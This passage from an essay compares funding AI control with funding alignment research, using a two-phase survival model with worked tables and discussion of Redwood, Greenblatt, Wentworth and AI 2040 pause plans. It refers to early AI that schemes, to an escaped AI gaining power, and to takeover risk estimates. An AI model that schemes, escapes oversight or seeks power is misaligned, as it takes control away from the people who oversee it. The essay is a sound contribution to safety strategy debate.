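P = (1 − a)(1 − b)

where a is the risk from early AI and b is the risk from superintelligence for those who survive early AI.

The commenter assumed an early risk of 10 percent and a later risk of 99 percent, which gives a 0.9 percent chance of survival. Spending a billion dollars on control would cut the early risk to 5 percent and raise survival to 0.95 percent. Spending it on alignment would cut the later risk to 98 percent and raise survival to 1.8 percent, a gain about 18 times as large. Even perfect control could raise survival only to 1 percent. The commenter still thought both were worth billions, since even a small improvement in humanity's chances is worth a great deal, but these inputs strongly favor alignment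 when people have to choose.

Both figures are based on the assumption that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving a phase. If the risk is 10 percent, the odds of survival are 9 to 1, and doubling them to 18 to 1 reduces the risk to about 5 percent. The table applies the same assumption to other inputs.

| Early risk | Later risk | Survival now | If spent on early risk | If spent on later risk |
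|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 10% | 45% | 60% | 47% |
| 10% | 22% | 70% | 74% | 79% |

In the middle row, most of the risk comes early, and control is a much better investment. The last row applies Greenblatt's division to an illustrative total risk of 30 percent, which puts 10 points early and 20 later. The later risk appears as 22 percent because it applies only to the 90 percent of cases that survive early AI.

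Doubling the odds of surviving a phase with risk r multiplies the overall chance of survival by 2/(2 − r). This factor is 1.05 for a risk of 10 percent, 1.33 for 50 percent and 1.98 for 99 percent. Money that would double the odds in either phase therefore raises the overall chance of survival more if it is spent on the riskier one.

But a dollar may improve the odds of survival more in one phase than in the other. For small improvements, the percentage gain in the chance of survival is roughly the phase's risk multiplied by the percentage gain in the odds of surviving it. If the risk is 10 percent in the phase control addresses and 99 percent in the other, control would have to improve the odds about ten times as much per dollar to be the better choice. With Greenblatt's division of the risk, a little over twice as much would be enough. If effort should be proportional to risk times tractability,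 his preference for working on early schemers makes sense only if he thinks that work is about three times as tractable.

Researchers disagree widely about how large the risk is. Wentworth considers the later risk very high. But Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. His new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment. If the total risk is 8 percent, doubling the odds of survival in either phase adds at most about 4 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, so the choice between phases matters much less than it does to Wentworth.

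### Control's effect on the later risk

The model treats the two phases as separate, so control can reduce only the early risk. It leaves out the main benefit that defenders of control claim, that people could use controlled AI to reduce the risk from superintelligence.

If the earlier risk is 10 percent and the later risk is 99 percent, control would do as much good as alignment research if it also cut the later risk to about 98.1 percent. That reduction is nearly as large as the one the commenter expected from spending the money directly on alignment. It could happen if controlled AI did a lot of sound alignment research, but nothing in the model justifies assuming this.

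Control could also make the later risk worse, for example by making companies overconfident or by preventing the accidents that Kulveit thinks would alert people. With the same inputs, control would lose its benefit if it raised the later risk from 99 to 99.05 percent. But if the earlier risk is 50 percent and the later risk is 10 percent, control would have to raise the later risk to about 32 percent before it did more harm than good.

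People who expect most of the danger early can therefore support control for its direct protection, even if they doubt that it buys much time. For people who share Wentworth's expectations, the case for control depends almost entirely on its indirect effects, which nobody has measured.

Some of these effects don't depend on AI doing good alignment research. A commenter who praised Wentworth's essay thought it underweighted the chance that AI short of superintelligence would produce convincing evidence that racing ahead is dangerous. Control could help a little by letting researchers experiment on such AI. Another commenter replied that people would also find it easier to be cautious if they weren't negotiating with an escaped AI that was gaining power.

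### When time is short

Short timelines are one of the main arguments for control. Under the forecast used at *ControlConf 2026*, there is a one-in-four chance that superintelligence arrives by mid-2029. If it does, slow alignment research will be far from finished. Redwood called control "ready-to-go" because companies could start without a scientific breakthrough. Redwood also thought that none of the research that might make control obsolete was overwhelmingly likely to succeed, and that some might fail even with ten more years.

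In a footnote to its 2024 essay, Redwood imagined a company with two safety teams, one much more competent than the other. To reduce risk over the next eight years, Redwood would have the better team work on control and the other on making sure the company's models weren't scheming. In the discussion below Xu's post, a Redwood researcher explained that this was meant for a company that, at some point before 2032, expects dangerously powerful AI within a year. It was not a recommendation for research in the years before then.

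Researchers can leave some control work until late, but not alignment research that needs years of human thought. One of Harris's commenters likes control partly because researchers will be able to run the experiments at "crunch time", on the actual models and in the setting that matters. If so, current work should focus on preparing for those experiments.

But if human researchers won't finish in time, AI has to do much of the remaining work. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's essay concluded that, with short timelines, the success of control depends almost entirely on whether controlled AI can come up with new research agendas. A defender of control replied that developers might need only trustworthy AI somewhat better than humans, and that building it might not require new agendas. The first participant agreed that this made the plan look much better, but thought that trusting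 an AI enough to stop monitoring it still raised very open research questions.

In the two-phase model, if the early risk is 10 percent and the later risk is 99 percent, halving the early risk adds about 0.05 percentage points to the chance of survival. If using the window well would cut the later risk to 50 percent, the same control work adds 2.5 points, fifty times as much. Short timelines therefore favor control only if companies spend the window on alignment and people can recognize good results.

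They also don't make human alignment research worthless. One commenter suggested that researchers should use controlled AIs to help with their existing projects instead of asking an AI to "solve alignment" and doing what it says. Well-defined questions, good tests and half-finished theories would make that easier. In Anthropic's August trial, agents could make progress on ten failures partly because people had already built benchmarks for them. AI might be able to finish projects that people could not finish by 2029.

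Short timelines may even reduce the early risk. Greenblatt has become less worried about scheming before AI research is fully automated, partly because he expects full automation to come sooner and through current methods, which makes the first such systems less likely to reason in ways that people can't read. But he has also come to expect less competent AI companies, somewhat faster progress once AI does the research, and less political will. He now thinks misalignment is technically easier to deal with at a given level of capability, but that the world will handle it worse.

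### Control alongside a slowdown

Some critics think control makes sense mainly in combination with a pause or slowdown. One commenter on Wentworth's essay wanted control's advocates to say clearly that their strategy also includes some kind of pause on developing superintelligence. Without a pause, the commenter argued, AI would speed up research on superintelligence as well as alignment, and alignment would still finish too late. The commenter also thought that surveilling huge numbers of misaligned AIs and making them work might be a moral horror, acceptable only if it had a real chance of preventing disaster.

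Control researchers replied that they had never offered control as a complete plan. In its essay, Redwood had asked companies to hold off on wildly superintelligent AI for as long as weaker AI could solve the critical problems. It had also suggested that the public should ask for this and that governments might eventually require control through regulation or an international agreement. In response to the moral objection, one defender thought it was important to find out what AIs want and try to provide it, for instance by preserving them so that people could compensate them later.

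This is a fair reply to the charge that control researchers ignore the need for delay, but it doesn't show that control makes delay more likely. In the comments on Xu's post, Wei Dai argued that better control makes AI more economically useful, which speeds up the race and makes a pause harder to achieve. He expected companies to use controlled AI to work out how to control the next, more powerful AI, and the situation to become more fragile as this continued.

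A defender answered that the most valuable control research probably has little commercial use, and that AI might progress about 5 percent faster if everybody who might do control research worked on capabilities instead. Control research itself should speed up AI much less than that. OpenAI's experience in August 2026 counts somewhat against this reply, because the company had to improve its safeguards before it resumed training. The researchers involved may have affected the pace of development more than one would expect from a group of their size.

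The same defender thought a pause just before AI becomes uncontrollable would be easier to argue for than a pause now, and more useful for research. Developers would give up more by stopping then, and more of them would be close to the frontier, so the pause would take more coordination. The defender still expected it to be easier to arrange overall. Another participant doubted that control would buy much time with the coordination that exists today. This participant thought the hard part was working out how controlled AI could help bring about a global moratorium or solve the hardest parts of alignment, and that few people in control were working on either.

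Political will may matter more than how research effort is divided. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent if strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work, and at 75 percent if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. He still concluded that most work should go toward two less favorable cases. In one, a leading company uses its lead of 2 to 9 months for safety work. In the other, a small team inside a company has little support and limited computing power. Both cases rely on AI company staff, who can prepare without waiting for a treaty.

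AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a decade-long slowdown, "Plan A", in which countries would pause training, agree on rules and then resume, continuing research on both alignment and control. The alternative, "Plan S", is a complete pause.

In a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's writers, and his colleagues say that the choice between pausing AI development completely and continuing slowly depends partly on whether an agreement would last. They favor a complete pause if it would last and more capable AI would add little to safety research. If the agreement is fragile and more capable AI would be both helpful and safe, they favor continuing slowly. They think a complete pause would plausibly collapse within about a decade and lead to another race. Control makes Plan A more attractive because it lets people use more capable AI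 during the slowdown. It would be less useful under a complete pause at today's level of capability. The summary also notes that Plan A does little to reward safety research, so alignment could be underfunded even with ten extra years.

A company that has only a few months has a harder choice. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* recommends pausing at the point where AI could take over the safety work, even if that is beyond the last level of capability at which the company's safeguards are reliable. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some extra risk of losing control early in exchange for more time to make the handover safe.

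In the two-phase model, this can be a good trade. If the early risk is 10 percent and the later risk is 50 percent, the chance of surviving both is 45 percent. Letting the early risk rise to 20 percent would be worth it if the extra time cut the later risk below about 44 percent. But the company would take on the added early risk immediately, and it could not measure in advance how much the later risk would fall.
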